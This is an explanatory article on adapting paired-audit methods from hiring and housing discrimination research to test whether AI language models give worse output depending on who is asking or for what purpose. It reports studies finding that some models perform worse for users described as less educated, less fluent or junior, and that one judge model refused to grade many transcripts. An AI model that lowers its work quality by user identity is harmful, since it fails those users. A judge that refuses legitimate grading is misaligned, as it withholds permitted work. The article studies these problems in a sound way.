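# Testing the quality of AI output with the paired-audit methods of discrimination research

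## How paired tests of discrimination work, and how they carry over to AI models

A paired test of discrimination is an experiment in which two applicants, alike except for one trait, approach the same employer, landlord or lender, and a researcher compares the treatment they get. The method is generally called an audit study. In the written form, called a correspondence study, the applicants are fictitious and the researcher controls everything the decision-maker sees. The two applications are called a matched pair, and the detail that differs between them, most often a name, is called the cue. Fair-housing groups in the United States have sent out pairs of testers since the 1960s, and British researchers were running correspondence tests of employers by about 1970.

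In the past few years, researchers have applied the same design to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People now use these models to screen job applicants, write software and answer medical questions. A matched pair of requests can show whether a model does worse work for some people or purposes than for others. Researchers developed the method because of a difficulty with ordinary records, and records of AI use have the same difficulty.

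### Unequal treatment and unequal circumstances

In the late 1990s African Americans were twice as likely as White Americans to be unemployed, and those with jobs earned nearly 25 percent less. Labour statistics could not settle the dispute over whether employers treated equally qualified applicants differently by race, as Bertrand and Mullainathan explained in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). A researcher can compare Black and White workers with the same schooling and experience, but any remaining gap could come from differences that the employer saw and the survey did not record.

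White and minority households differ on average in employment, income, assets and debts (Turner, Santos and colleagues, 2013, *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*), so a gap in home ownership reflects both how agents act today and what buyers can afford. Economists use the term "benchmark test" for a comparison of decision rates that adjusts for such differences. For instance, a bank's records allow a comparison of Black and White applicants with similar credit scores, income and savings. If the loan officer also weighed something missing from the records, the comparison can point to discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists.

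Suppose a software company's logs show that an AI model writes buggier code for hospitals than for banks. The model may be doing worse work because the client is a hospital, or hospitals may ask for harder programs, describe them less clearly, or run them on older systems. Adjusting for the length or difficulty of the request helps only as far as the logs record what made the request hard. Researchers can avoid this problem by writing the requests themselves.

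### The résumé experiment of 2004

Bertrand and Mullainathan did this for hiring. They took résumés that job seekers had posted on two websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker group. To avoid copying any real person, they used Boston résumés in Chicago and Chicago résumés in Boston, replacing the schools and employers with local ones.

Next the researchers needed a cue for race. They used first names from Massachusetts birth certificates for 1974 to 1979, choosing ones that were far more common in one racial group than in the other. A cue works only if the recipient picks it up, so before sending anything they went to public places in Chicago and asked 30 people about each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many respondents did not hear them that way.

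Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 help-wanted ads from the Sunday papers, for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. Most ads got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. One résumé of each kind, chosen at random, got a Black-sounding name, and the other two got White-sounding names. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own telephone number and voice mailbox, so the researchers could match every employer's message to a résumé. They recorded whether each résumé drew a callback, meaning an invitation by phone or e-mail to interview.

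Each employer received four different résumés, because a manager would have noticed the same career history under two names. Names were assigned at random, so the same résumé went out sometimes under a White name and sometimes under a Black one, and differences in experience or layout averaged out between the groups over the whole experiment. The final samples were closely matched. Résumés averaged 7.86 years of experience under White names and 7.83 under Black names, and 72 percent in both groups listed a college degree.

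The researchers sent 4,870 résumés, half with White names and half with Black names. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with Black names 6.45 percent, a gap of 3.20 percentage points, or about 50 percent more callbacks for White names. In this sample, a White name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

The result looks less stark when counted by ad. About 88 percent of employers treated the two groups equally, but nearly all of these called nobody. About 8.4 percent favoured the White names and 3.5 percent the Black names. A single ad favouring either group is weak evidence, because a manager may call one of four reasonable candidates for no particular reason. The evidence is the gap between 8.4 and 3.5 percent, which chance would almost never produce in a sample this size.

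Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged several limits of their experiment. It measured callbacks, so it could not show who would be hired or what they would be paid. It covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, and people also find work in other ways. It used names to indicate race, but a name only suggests race and may suggest other things too.

### From a labour market to a single firm

The 2004 experiment sent at most four applications to each ad and measured an average over many employers, so its data could not identify any particular employer as a discriminator. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), changed the design to make that possible. They chose 108 very large companies and aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies at each, all in different counties. They sent eight applications per vacancy in four pairs, each with one Black and one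 White name, and waited a day or two between pairs so that employers would not suspect a test. The researchers wrote software that submitted most of the applications.

The total came to 83,643 applications for 11,114 jobs. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the applicants with White names within 30 days and 23.0 percent of those with Black names. The gap of 2.1 percentage points is 9 percent of the contact rate for applicants with Black names. That proportion is much smaller than in 2004, partly because these employers contacted many more applicants overall.

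The racial gap in contact rates differed between firms by almost as much as the average gap, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than about one of the 23 to be a mistake. Men and women had equal contact rates on average, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out. So there can be a lot of unequal treatment even when the average gap across many decision-makers is zero.

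### Why housing tests record more than a yes or no

Research on housing discrimination has traditionally used live testers. In a typical test, two people, one White and one from a minority group, visit the same agent with the same cover story and finances good enough for the home. Each separately records what happened. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has run four national studies of this kind, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The 2012 study included 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas.

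HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) describes the weaknesses of using live testers. Researchers can't assign race to people at random, so two testers always differ in other ways too, however carefully they are matched and trained. Testers also usually know what the study is about, and their expectations can affect how they behave and what they report. Bertrand and Mullainathan raised the same problems with in-person tests of employers, and added that these tests are expensive. If a study can afford only a few pairs of testers, one badly matched pair can account for its whole result.

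Housing tests make up for this by measuring more. A test with fictitious job applicants records only whether the employer calls back, while a housing test records how well an agent serves a home seeker. HUD's testers note whether they get an appointment, whether the agent has anything available, how many homes the agent mentions, how many the agent shows, and at what rent. Housing tests also focus on these earlier steps because testers may not legally submit a false rental or loan application, so they never reach the final decision.

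The 2012 results show why it is worth recording the details of each visit. Minority renters got appointments about as often as White renters, and nearly everyone who met an agent heard of at least one available home. A study that recorded only those outcomes would have found almost no difference in treatment. But Black renters heard of 11.4 percent fewer homes than equally qualified White renters, and Black buyers heard of 17.0 percent fewer than equally qualified White buyers. Agents also showed Black buyers 17.7 percent fewer homes. Turner and colleagues describe how outright refusal, common in 1977, has become rare, while minority customers are still offered fewer homes. A customer could not detect this alone, because someone who hears of three apartments does not know that the previous visitor heard of about four.

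Measuring more outcomes adds noise. In about half of the in-person rental visits, one tester heard about more homes than the other. Much of that was chance, since a unit may go off the market between two visits or one agent may be in more of a hurry than another. HUD therefore reports a gross measure, the share of tests that favoured the White tester, and a net measure, which subtracts the share that favoured the minority tester. The share of tests in which the White tester heard about more homes was 9 percentage points higher than the share in which the Black tester did. Turner and colleagues emphasise the net measure and call it a conservative lower bound. The subtraction cancels out chance differences, but it also cancels out any real preference for minority clients, much as the average over firms in the hiring study concealed some firms' preference for men and others' preference for women.

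The study probably also understates discrimination because every tester was plainly well qualified, and earlier research had found more discrimination against home seekers who were closer to the borderline. Tests of AI can similarly understate a gap if the tasks are so easy that a model nearly always succeeds.

E-mail let researchers test for housing discrimination with the same control as in the résumé study. In 2009, for *Do Landlords Discriminate in the Rental Housing Market?*, Hanson and Hawley e-mailed 4,728 landlords who had advertised on Craigslist in ten US cities. Each landlord got two inquiries, one to three hours apart and in random order. The names came from the 2004 résumé study, and the researchers varied the wording as well. Of the landlords, 3,153 got one inquiry from a White-sounding name and one from a Black-sounding name. Nearly 80 percent of these answered both or neither.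 Another 12.5 percent answered only the White name and about 8 percent only the Black name, for a net gap of 4.5 points. The landlords had no actors to react to, and the researchers chose every word of each inquiry. But like the résumé study, this one recorded only whether there was a reply, not how many homes the landlord would have offered.

### Putting a language model in the employer's place

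A large language model generates text in response to a user's text, called the prompt. Companies that build products on a model usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's prompt, such as a role to play or a format to follow. The model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. For each piece, it computes the probability of every possible continuation and normally picks one at random, choosing more probable ones more often. The same prompt, sent twice, can therefore produce two different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less probable pieces. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one.

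Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted the 2022 hiring experiment for language models. They took 6,007 real job postings and wrote pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for the name, using names from the lists in the two résumé studies. They used the system prompt to instruct the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word, "yes" for a callback or "no" for none. Each prompt contained a posting and one profile. They set the temperature to zero and ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models.

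OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, gave both members of a pair the same answer about 94 percent of the time. It said yes to the White name alone in 953 pairs and to the Black name alone in 443. Subtracting one from the other, as for the landlords, leaves 510 pairs out of 24,024, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. That is close to the gap Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. None of the 13 newer models favoured White names to a statistically significant degree, and several leaned towards Black names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, in a small model that Meta released in 2024.

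Each part of the résumé study has a counterpart here, and the same parts serve for a test that has nothing to do with hiring:

| Part of the design | Résumé study | Hiring audit of a model | Quality audit of a coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Employer | Model | Model |
| What it receives | Résumé | Prompt with a job posting and a profile | Prompt with a programming task |
| Cue | Applicant's name | Applicant's name | Who the program is for |
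| Response | Callback or silence | "Yes" or "no" | A program |
| Comparison | Callback rates | Rates of "yes" | Shares of programs that work |

The last column describes a test for context-dependent quality, which is a change in the quality of a model's output caused by a detail that should not affect it. For example, a function that sorts dates is the same whether a school or a casino will use it. If a model writes it correctly 90 percent of the time for the school and 80 percent for the casino, the quality gap is 10 percentage points. Some details should change the answer. A beginner may need a longer explanation than an expert, and a dose that suits an adult may harm a child. The researcher therefore has to decide beforehand, for each task, which details should not affect the quality of the output.

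### What gets easier

Tests of AI models can match pairs exactly. In the 2022 experiment, the two members of a pair differed in more than race, because the researchers drew sex, age, schooling and work history separately for each application and relied on large numbers to even them out. Gao and colleagues could change the name and keep every other character the same, because a model normally handles each request with no memory of having just read the same profile. Kline and colleagues had to wait a day or more between pairs to avoid detection, but a model can be sent the second request immediately or at the same time as the first.

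Researchers can also have a model rate the same application 50 times with no memory of its earlier ratings, which they cannot do with a human manager. In the supplement to their study *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had models rate applications for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. At default settings, repeated ratings of the same application varied by around half a point. The differences between groups that they hoped to detect were around a tenth of a point, so one pair of ratings could not have reliably shown them. They could also test whether each model recognized the cue for race and gender, by showing it an application and asking for the applicant's race and gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan had to test their cue on passers-by instead of the people making the decisions.

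Most of the legal and practical limits on human audits also disappear when the test subject is an AI model. No employer spends time on fictitious applicants, and a researcher can follow the process past the point where HUD's testers must stop. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,484 anonymous résumés into twelve versions each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models read every version in two different roles and were asked for a salary estimate, a list of suitable jobs and a short written assessment. The study planned 1,490,400 requests, about 18 times the number of applications in the 2022 experiment, and included the question about pay that the 2004 study could not examine.

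### What gets harder

Sending many requests to one model still tests only one decision-maker. The 11,114 jobs in the 2022 experiment involved managers all over the country, so the average gap described a sizeable part of the labour market. But the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues sent to GPT-3.5-turbo describe one version of one product, under one system prompt. OpenAI's later models behaved differently. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. A result may not hold for the next model, which the developer can release before the audit of the old one is published.

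The same fact helps when the aim is to study a single decision-maker. Kline and colleagues needed about a thousand applications per company to draw any conclusions about individual firms, and even then could single out only 23 of 108. Researchers testing AI usually want to study one particular model, and they can keep sending requests until the answer is clear for that model and that set of tasks.

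Open-ended output is the harder problem. The hiring audits above could use the traditional method because the model had to answer with a word or a number. Most people who use a model get paragraphs or programs, and two paragraphs can differ in many ways. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the conclusion about the models depended on which of three outputs was examined. Every model in both roles estimated a higher average salary for the male versions, by 1 to 3 percent. The lists of recommended jobs leaned only very slightly towards managerial posts for men. The written assessments described the female versions with more words for warmth and fewer for drive, though largely because the researchers had put such words into the résumés as part of the cue.

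Differences between texts may also have no consistent direction. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), a study of model-written résumé summaries, found that the same career could get a different evaluative slant depending on the name attached, with no group consistently better or worse off. A net measure of the kind HUD prefers would be near zero here, even though the difference still affects a candidate who gets a lukewarm summary.

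To compare long answers in bulk, researchers need to score them. For code, they can simply run the program against a set of tests and record whether it passes. For advice or prose, many studies use a judge model, a second language model that grades the output against written criteria. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) calls such graders "autoraters" and treats their use as a normal part of evaluation. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) first used a single judge model, but it refused to grade many of the transcripts, so the study switched to the average of three judges from different developers. In a paired test, the judge should also not see the cue. If it reads that the code is for a casino, its score may reflect its reaction to casinos rather than the quality of the code.

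Every study described so far is an outcome-based audit, meaning that it compares results (callbacks, homes shown, scores, pass rates) and not how the decision-maker reached them. The name is easily confused with the economists' "outcome test", which looks at the later success of the people selected, for example whether Black borrowers who got loans repaid them more often than White borrowers did (Gaebler and Goel, 2025, *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*). An outcome-based audit doesn't need this follow-up. It also doesn't require access to the model's internal workings, so an outsider with ordinary paid access can carry one out without the developer's help.

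## What a difference within a matched pair proves

Suppose a model writes worse code for a casino than for a school. To conclude that the model treats casinos worse, a researcher needs an argument with four steps:

1. The two requests differ only in the cue.
2. The cue has no bearing on what a good answer is.
3. The outputs differ by more than chance.
4. So the model treats the cue as a reason for worse work.

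The researcher can copy the text so that the two requests differ only in the cue, and can run many tasks to check whether a difference in output is due to chance. More data won't settle whether the cue ought to matter, which the researcher has to judge from the task.

Two outputs can also differ without either being worse. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) tested two models with 30 requests for career advice, each sent under eight user identities. The models refused nobody, and their answers averaged about 150 words for every identity. But the amount of hedging (words such as "might" and "perhaps") varied with the identity. Hedged advice may be less useful or more honest, so the difference alone does not show that either answer is worse.

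The word "reason" needs care too, because an outcome-based audit can't show what happened inside the model.

### Details that should change the answer

Whether a cue such as the patient's sex should change a model's answer depends on the question. If a user asks what could cause sudden pain low in the abdomen, a good answer for a 30-year-old woman mentions ectopic pregnancy, and a good answer for a man of the same age does not. If a model gave both the same list, one of them would get a bad answer. If the user asks how to treat a small burn on the hand, the patient's sex should make no difference, and a less complete answer for women would count against the model.

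Many tests do not make this distinction. According to *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) rest on the assumption that a fair model treats all groups the same. A model that ignored the patient's sex in both medical questions could do well on such tests.

Differences in answers about pay are harder to interpret. A nurse's salary depends on the city, so the answer should take the city into account, though the city would be irrelevant to a request for a database query. If the cue is the user's sex, a model that predicts a lower salary for a woman may be more accurate, because women earn less than men in many jobs. But if she wants to know how much to ask for, the lower figure is bad advice, because it carries the existing gap into her next contract. "What salary should I expect?" could be a request for a prediction or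 for advice. The higher salary estimates for men that Keita and colleagues found could likewise be read as more accurate predictions or as bad advice to women.

In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether a cue is relevant by removing it and checking whether the information needed for the answer has changed. They had a language model make this judgment, but it may share the assumptions of the model under test. In an audit, it would be safer to have experts make the judgment before anyone has seen the outputs.

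### A beginner asks for code

A user's stated inexperience may rightly change how much the model explains, but the program should work all the same.

Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, tested this with 1,055 contest-style programming problems. They told the model that it was assisting a developer from Brazil, India or Spain, who was a woman, a man or non-binary, and who was either a junior with one year of experience or a senior with seven. They used all 18 combinations, plus a version of the prompt with no description. A program counted as correct if it passed every hidden test.

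Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6 percent of the problems when the prompt had no description of a developer. It did worse with each of the 18 descriptions, by between 0.2 and 3.6 percentage points. After Gupta and colleagues corrected for making 18 comparisons, only the drop for a junior, non-binary Indian developer was statistically significant. With that description, the model failed 78 problems it had solved without it and solved 40 it had failed without it. The 18 drops are weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be, because each comparison used the same single run of the plain prompt. If that run scored high by chance, every description would look harmful.

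The comparison with the plain prompt also changes too much at once, because the other prompt adds a passage about nationality, gender and experience, and any extra text might worsen a model's output. Comparing a junior with a senior of the same nationality and gender isolates experience. In the published figures, the junior got fewer correct programs in eight of the nine such pairs, and juniors averaged 65.4 percent correct against 66.5 percent for seniors. That gap is small, but chance alone would produce a split this lopsided only about one time in 25.

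The other model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, instead did better with every description, by 3.4 to 5.7 percent. The researchers excluded about a fifth of its answers, mostly to hard problems, because they were incomplete.

### Dislike and guesswork

Economists distinguish two reasons an employer might treat equal applicants unequally. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described in 1957, the employer dislikes dealing with a group and will give up money to avoid doing so. In statistical discrimination, which Edmund Phelps modelled in 1972, the employer uses group membership to guess something the application doesn't show, such as skill.

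Dislike of a group and statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses an applicant's group to guess at their ability, produce the same kind of gap in a paired test. Giving the employer more information can help tell them apart, because it leaves less to guess. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) reports an experiment with employers in the car industry. Among applicants with no work experience, those with White names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with Black names. Among applicants with one previous job of a similar kind, the gap was 4 points. This pattern fits statistical discrimination, although an employer with a mild dislike of Black applicants might also set it aside for a stronger candidate.

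Without disliking anyone, a language model might do worse work in response to a cue about the user. It might do so without drawing any conclusion about what the user needs, or it might guess at those needs and write for the guess. For example, it might give a junior developer a simple method because a faster one would be hard to follow. In the contest problems, where each program had six seconds to run, a simple method could fail for being slow. Even if the guess is right about most beginners, it doesn't help one whose program fails. A researcher could test whether the model is guessing by adding a sentence to both requests saying that speed matters most. If the gap closed, guessing would be the likelier cause.

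### Adapted help and worse help

Some differences in how a model answers different users are good teaching. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) describes the "expertise reversal effect", in which detailed guidance that helps novices can become less effective as people gain experience. A model that gave every user equally long explanations would serve some of them badly.

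Zhang and colleagues hold that a model may adjust its tone or level of explanation to the user but should keep the facts the same. They asked Meta's Llama 3.3 questions with one true and one false answer under 18 stated identities, and its accuracy differed by up to 3.8 percent between identities. The level of explanation can't account for that difference, since the model only had to choose between two answers.

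In longer answers, it is harder to tell whether a difference makes one answer worse, and a researcher who decides this after seeing the results can defend almost any conclusion. If the model writes less for women, the researcher can call the answers curt or concise, and if it writes more, thorough or patronising. The researcher therefore has to fix the standard of quality before the test.

In the coding study, a lower score may not mean worse code. Gupta and colleagues also scored each program on a maintainability index, which is meant to show how easy the code is to understand and change. The average was 75.6 for the plain prompt and 65.8 for a junior Spanish woman, which looks like a serious decline. (Gupta and colleagues call this effect large in their results section but call all such effects negligible in their abstract.) But the index depends partly on the number of lines, and they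 warn that the text the model often wrote in the user's own language may have lowered the scores. A Spanish beginner may want comments in Spanish, in which case the index lowered the score for something that helped her.

Users' opinions are also an unsafe standard of quality. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), programmers tried to fix faulty code using either the usual error messages or versions that a language model had rewritten. They found the rewritten messages more readable and less demanding, but did not reliably repair more of the code. If an audit found that only some users got the rewritten messages, its conclusion would depend on whether it judged quality by satisfaction or by working repairs.

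Users sometimes disagree about what counts as a better answer. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) reports that models gave different advice when a user disclosed being autistic. Some participants considered the changes biased, and others found them helpful. No general score for "good advice" would settle that disagreement, but a researcher could still set a narrower standard, such as whether both answers mention the same options.

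### Can race change while all else stays fixed?

Everything so far assumes that a researcher can change one detail about a person and leave the rest alone. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, denies this for race. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up and gets a $50,000 bank loan with no collateral and no ID. On the usual account, discrimination is the effect of changing someone's race and nothing else about them. Kohler-Hausmann objects that race is a social position with a long history, which affects where people live, what schooling they get and how others interpret what they do. She therefore rejects treating it as a trait like freckles, which the same person could have or lack.

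Matching the résumés doesn't solve this problem. Segregation and neglect have left large average differences in quality between schools in Black and White neighbourhoods, so an employer may think less of a high school diploma when the applicant is Black. The researcher could put a well-known, mostly White school on both résumés, but an employer might draw different conclusions about a Black applicant who went there than about a White one. Kohler-Hausmann also imagines a man and a woman applying for a job with identical résumés and in identical skirts. The skirt means something different on each of them. Whether turning the man away is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks workplaces may fairly expect of men and women.

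She still thinks audit studies can provide strong evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment. But that agreement is a moral view that the experiment can't supply.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin had already proposed a way round the difficulty in 2011, which was to treat the experiment as changing the employer's perception of the applicant's race rather than the race itself. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, develops a related defence, in which the name matters because it signals race. Whether it signals anything else is a separate problem. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an experimenter could list an original as a forgery and see how much less buyers offer. The drop shows the effect of authenticity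 on price, although only the label has changed. In the same way, a résumé study can show an effect of race without assuming that race is biological or that anyone could change it.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that perceiving someone's race changes how people perceive everything else. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where people watch a woman wave a stick and move her lips. Observers see a witch casting a spell if she has a pointed hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself if she doesn't, so they perceive the same movements as different actions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite an experiment in which people were more likely to describe a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. They conclude that researchers must say openly what they think the perception of race includes and what equal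 treatment would be.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Weinberger accepts that a test can't show what makes unequal treatment wrong, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that tests of discrimination are possible. For audits of AI, the useful part of the objection is that the same text may make different requests. A model may take "a simple script" to mean a short one when a senior engineer asks and a basic one when a beginner does. The objection is weaker when the cue is the client's line of business and the task is narrow. For example, it is hard to see how the word "casino" could change the meaning of a request to sort dates.

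### Unequal histories

Another objection concerns what even a sound matched pair leaves out. Black and White applicants in the United States have different résumés on average, partly because of earlier discrimination, and a test that equalises résumés misses that harm. Bohren and colleagues define direct discrimination as the effect of the applicant's group on a decision when everything else on the application is held fixed. Systemic discrimination is the effect that reaches the decision through unequal treatment elsewhere, and total discrimination is the two together.

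In Bohren and colleagues' car-industry experiment, one previous job raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 percentage points. Employers were much less likely to call inexperienced applicants with Black names, so fewer of them would have had that job to list the next time they applied. The researchers combined the callback rates with counts of local vacancies and a survey of hiring managers. They estimated that systemic discrimination, which an ordinary correspondence study would have missed, made up about half of total discrimination in the second round of hiring.

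Their second experiment used a language model to write recommendation letters for fictitious applicants, some with men's names and some with women's. Hiring managers then rated three sets of applications. Set A had men's names and the letters written for men. Set B had women's names with those same letters, and set C had women's names with the letters written for women. The managers assigned 21 percent higher wages to set A than to set C, but wages for A and B did not differ significantly. Nearly all of the gap came from the letters. A test that used the same letters for men and women would have correctly shown that the managers were not discriminating, but it would not have detected that the letters written for women lowered their wages.

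Which traits a matched pair should share depends on what "equally qualified" means. Bohren and colleagues illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. The rule applied to everyone, so a comparison of Black and White employees with the same schooling would have shown no difference in treatment. But the Court found that the diploma was unrelated to whether someone could do the work. Among employees equally able to do the job, the rule put Black workers at a disadvantage.

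*How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* (Chicago Booth Review, 2024) describes how Erika Kirgios of the University of Chicago avoids unequal résumés by sending short e-mails that ask for help instead. In one study, she and her colleagues wrote to nearly 2,500 White male city councillors in the name of students who wanted career advice. The councillors were about 25 percent more likely to answer a woman or minority student who mentioned that identity than one who did not. A short e-mail can be realistic for any sender because it reveals so little of the sender's history, but for the same reason it can't measure how much that history disadvantages the sender.

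### Users whose requests are not alike

People's requests to AI models reflect their histories. *The AI Gap* (2025) reports that people from higher social classes write shorter and more abstract prompts, though the difference in abstractness is small. Wording can affect the quality of the result. In *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), every model tested wrote less correct code when the researchers rewrote the task descriptions in less proficient English. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), Zhou, Lin and Jurgens made 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help and gave them to 34 models. The models' answers mirrored weaker vocabulary and organisation, but not spelling mistakes, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse answers than the most fluent.

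A test that sends the same polished prompt under two descriptions of the user can't detect any of this. The three sets from the letters experiment could be adapted to measure both effects:

| Set | Letters experiment | Possible test of a coding model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's name, letter written for a man | "I am a senior developer", in a senior's wording |
| B | Woman's name, letter written for a man | "I am a junior developer", in the same senior's wording |
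| C | Woman's name, letter written for a woman | "I am a junior developer", in a junior's wording |

The difference between A and B is the direct effect of the description, and the difference between B and C is the effect of the wording. Both effects may affect the same people. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that models of that time did worse for users described as less educated or less proficient in English. People who fit those descriptions are also likely to write less fluent prompts.

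Whether a prompt's wording should affect the quality of the answer depends on what information the wording leaves out. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) recommends that chatbots give equally good answers to prompts that mean the same thing in different dialects. By that standard, if a request in clumsy English contains the same information as its better-written match, any loss of quality caused by the wording is a fault.

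Missing information can also lead to worse output. *SWE-Journey* (2026) presented the same programming tasks to coding assistants through four types of user, from someone who can't code to a software architect. The model GLM-5.2 failed to find the relevant part of the program 67.6 percent of the time when the user was a non-coder, and 33.0 percent of the time when the user was a new developer, who could point to evidence in the code. A model can't use a clue it never received, but it can ask for one. The assistants did ask the non-coders questions, mostly about how the product should behave. A researcher who compares sets B and C has to decide beforehand whether failing to ask a useful question counts as worse work.

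## Names and other signals of who is asking

When a researcher changes Emily to Lakisha on a résumé, the reader forms a different belief about the applicant's race. The reader may also form different beliefs about her age, her parents' income or where she grew up, and any of these could affect the decision. The experiment measures the combined effect of all these beliefs. To call this an effect of race, the researcher has to assume that the name changed only beliefs about race.

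Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call this assumption information equivalence. Suppose each reader sees version 0 or version 1 of a text. Let Bᵢ(0) and Bᵢ(1) stand for what reader i would believe, after each version, about all the background features that the researcher wants to hold fixed. The condition is:

Bᵢ(1) = Bᵢ(0) for every reader i

Random assignment does not guarantee this, because it makes the two groups of readers alike on average but leaves the two texts with different associations. If the condition fails, the measured effect may differ from the effect of the trait in size or even direction.

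### How one word changes many beliefs

An experiment by Dafoe and colleagues that didn't involve names showed how easily the condition fails. In 2015 they asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country that was building nuclear weapons. Some versions said the country was a democracy and others said it was not. The researchers then asked what the country had been like ten years earlier. People who had read about a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mostly White and Christian, and allied with the United States. With the basic version of the text, the two groups differed on all ten background beliefs measured.

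These readers reasonably assumed that a democracy would be richer, since democracies do tend to be. An employer can infer class from a first name in the same way.

The researchers tried three remedies. Telling readers to treat the country as an abstract case did not help. Adding facts about its trade and alliances narrowed the differences on those points and closely related ones, but readers still guessed about its religion and oil. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided the country's type of government. An officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, which stayed democratic if the president survived and became a dictatorship if not. Readers of the two endings had much more similar beliefs about the country's past.

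No such story can assign a person's race by chance, so an audit of race has to rely mainly on added facts. Dafoe and colleagues tested this with descriptions of welfare applicants who had names such as Emily or Latoya. When they added a rating of the applicant as a worker, her name had less effect on readers' beliefs about her work experience and criminal convictions. But it still affected whether they thought she grew up poor and whether they thought she would soon have another child. A researcher could keep adding facts, but at some point the profile would stop being believable.

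### What names signal besides race

How strongly a name signals race is tied to class. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked people what race they associated with various names. According to Contexts' *Black Names Aren't That Simple*, he took the names from New York birth records for 1994 to 2012, which include the mother's education. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose names such as Jalen and Nia, and people were less likely to perceive these names as Black than names such as DaShawn and Tanisha.

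A researcher who picks the most recognizable Black names also tends to pick names from less educated families. Names like Jalen and Nia have less of this association, but employers are also less likely to recognize them as Black. A study that compared Bria with Alison might find no discrimination simply because few employers would think Bria was Black.

*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) later confirmed that people notice the link with class, using data from five studies with at least 1,000 participants each. Johfre tested 228 American names and found that most also strongly signalled an age, and that people were much more likely to perceive older-sounding names as White. The ages people guessed poorly matched the average birth year of people with those names, so researchers can't use birth records to determine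 how old a name sounds.

In *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, Landgrave and Weller (2021) checked whether such associations affect how people are treated. In October 2018 they wrote to US state legislators, posing as college students who wanted help registering to vote. They used twelve names, four each for White, Black and Hispanic senders. Separately, they had online workers rate each name about 65 times. About 85 percent of raters thought Jamal Gaines was Black, and the same share thought Tyreke Brown was. But 45 percent thought Gaines was working class, compared with 20 percent for Brown.

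The e-mails went to 4,460 legislators, and names that sounded more working-class got fewer replies. The reply rate was about 3 percentage points lower for each 10-point increase in the percentage of raters who called a name working-class. Landgrave and Weller found this relationship within each racial group as well as across them. The estimate is based on only twelve names, so a name that did badly for some other reason could have affected it a lot.

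Other researchers have defended the use of names. In *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, Butler and Homola (2017) used an audit study to test whether people respond to something other than race, and concluded that racial names mostly signal race and not socioeconomic status. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found little evidence that the employers in their résumé experiment inferred class from names. These findings are compatible with the surveys, because people can associate a name with a class without acting on it in a particular decision. Researchers therefore have to check whether class matters for each kind of decision.

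### Choosing names and placing them

The simplest precaution is to test how people perceive the names before using them, and to ask about more than race. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides a database of the perceived race of 1,000 first names and 21 last names, along with ratings of 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. A researcher can use it to look for Black and White names that people perceive as similar in class. Using several names per group also helps, because no single name decides the result.

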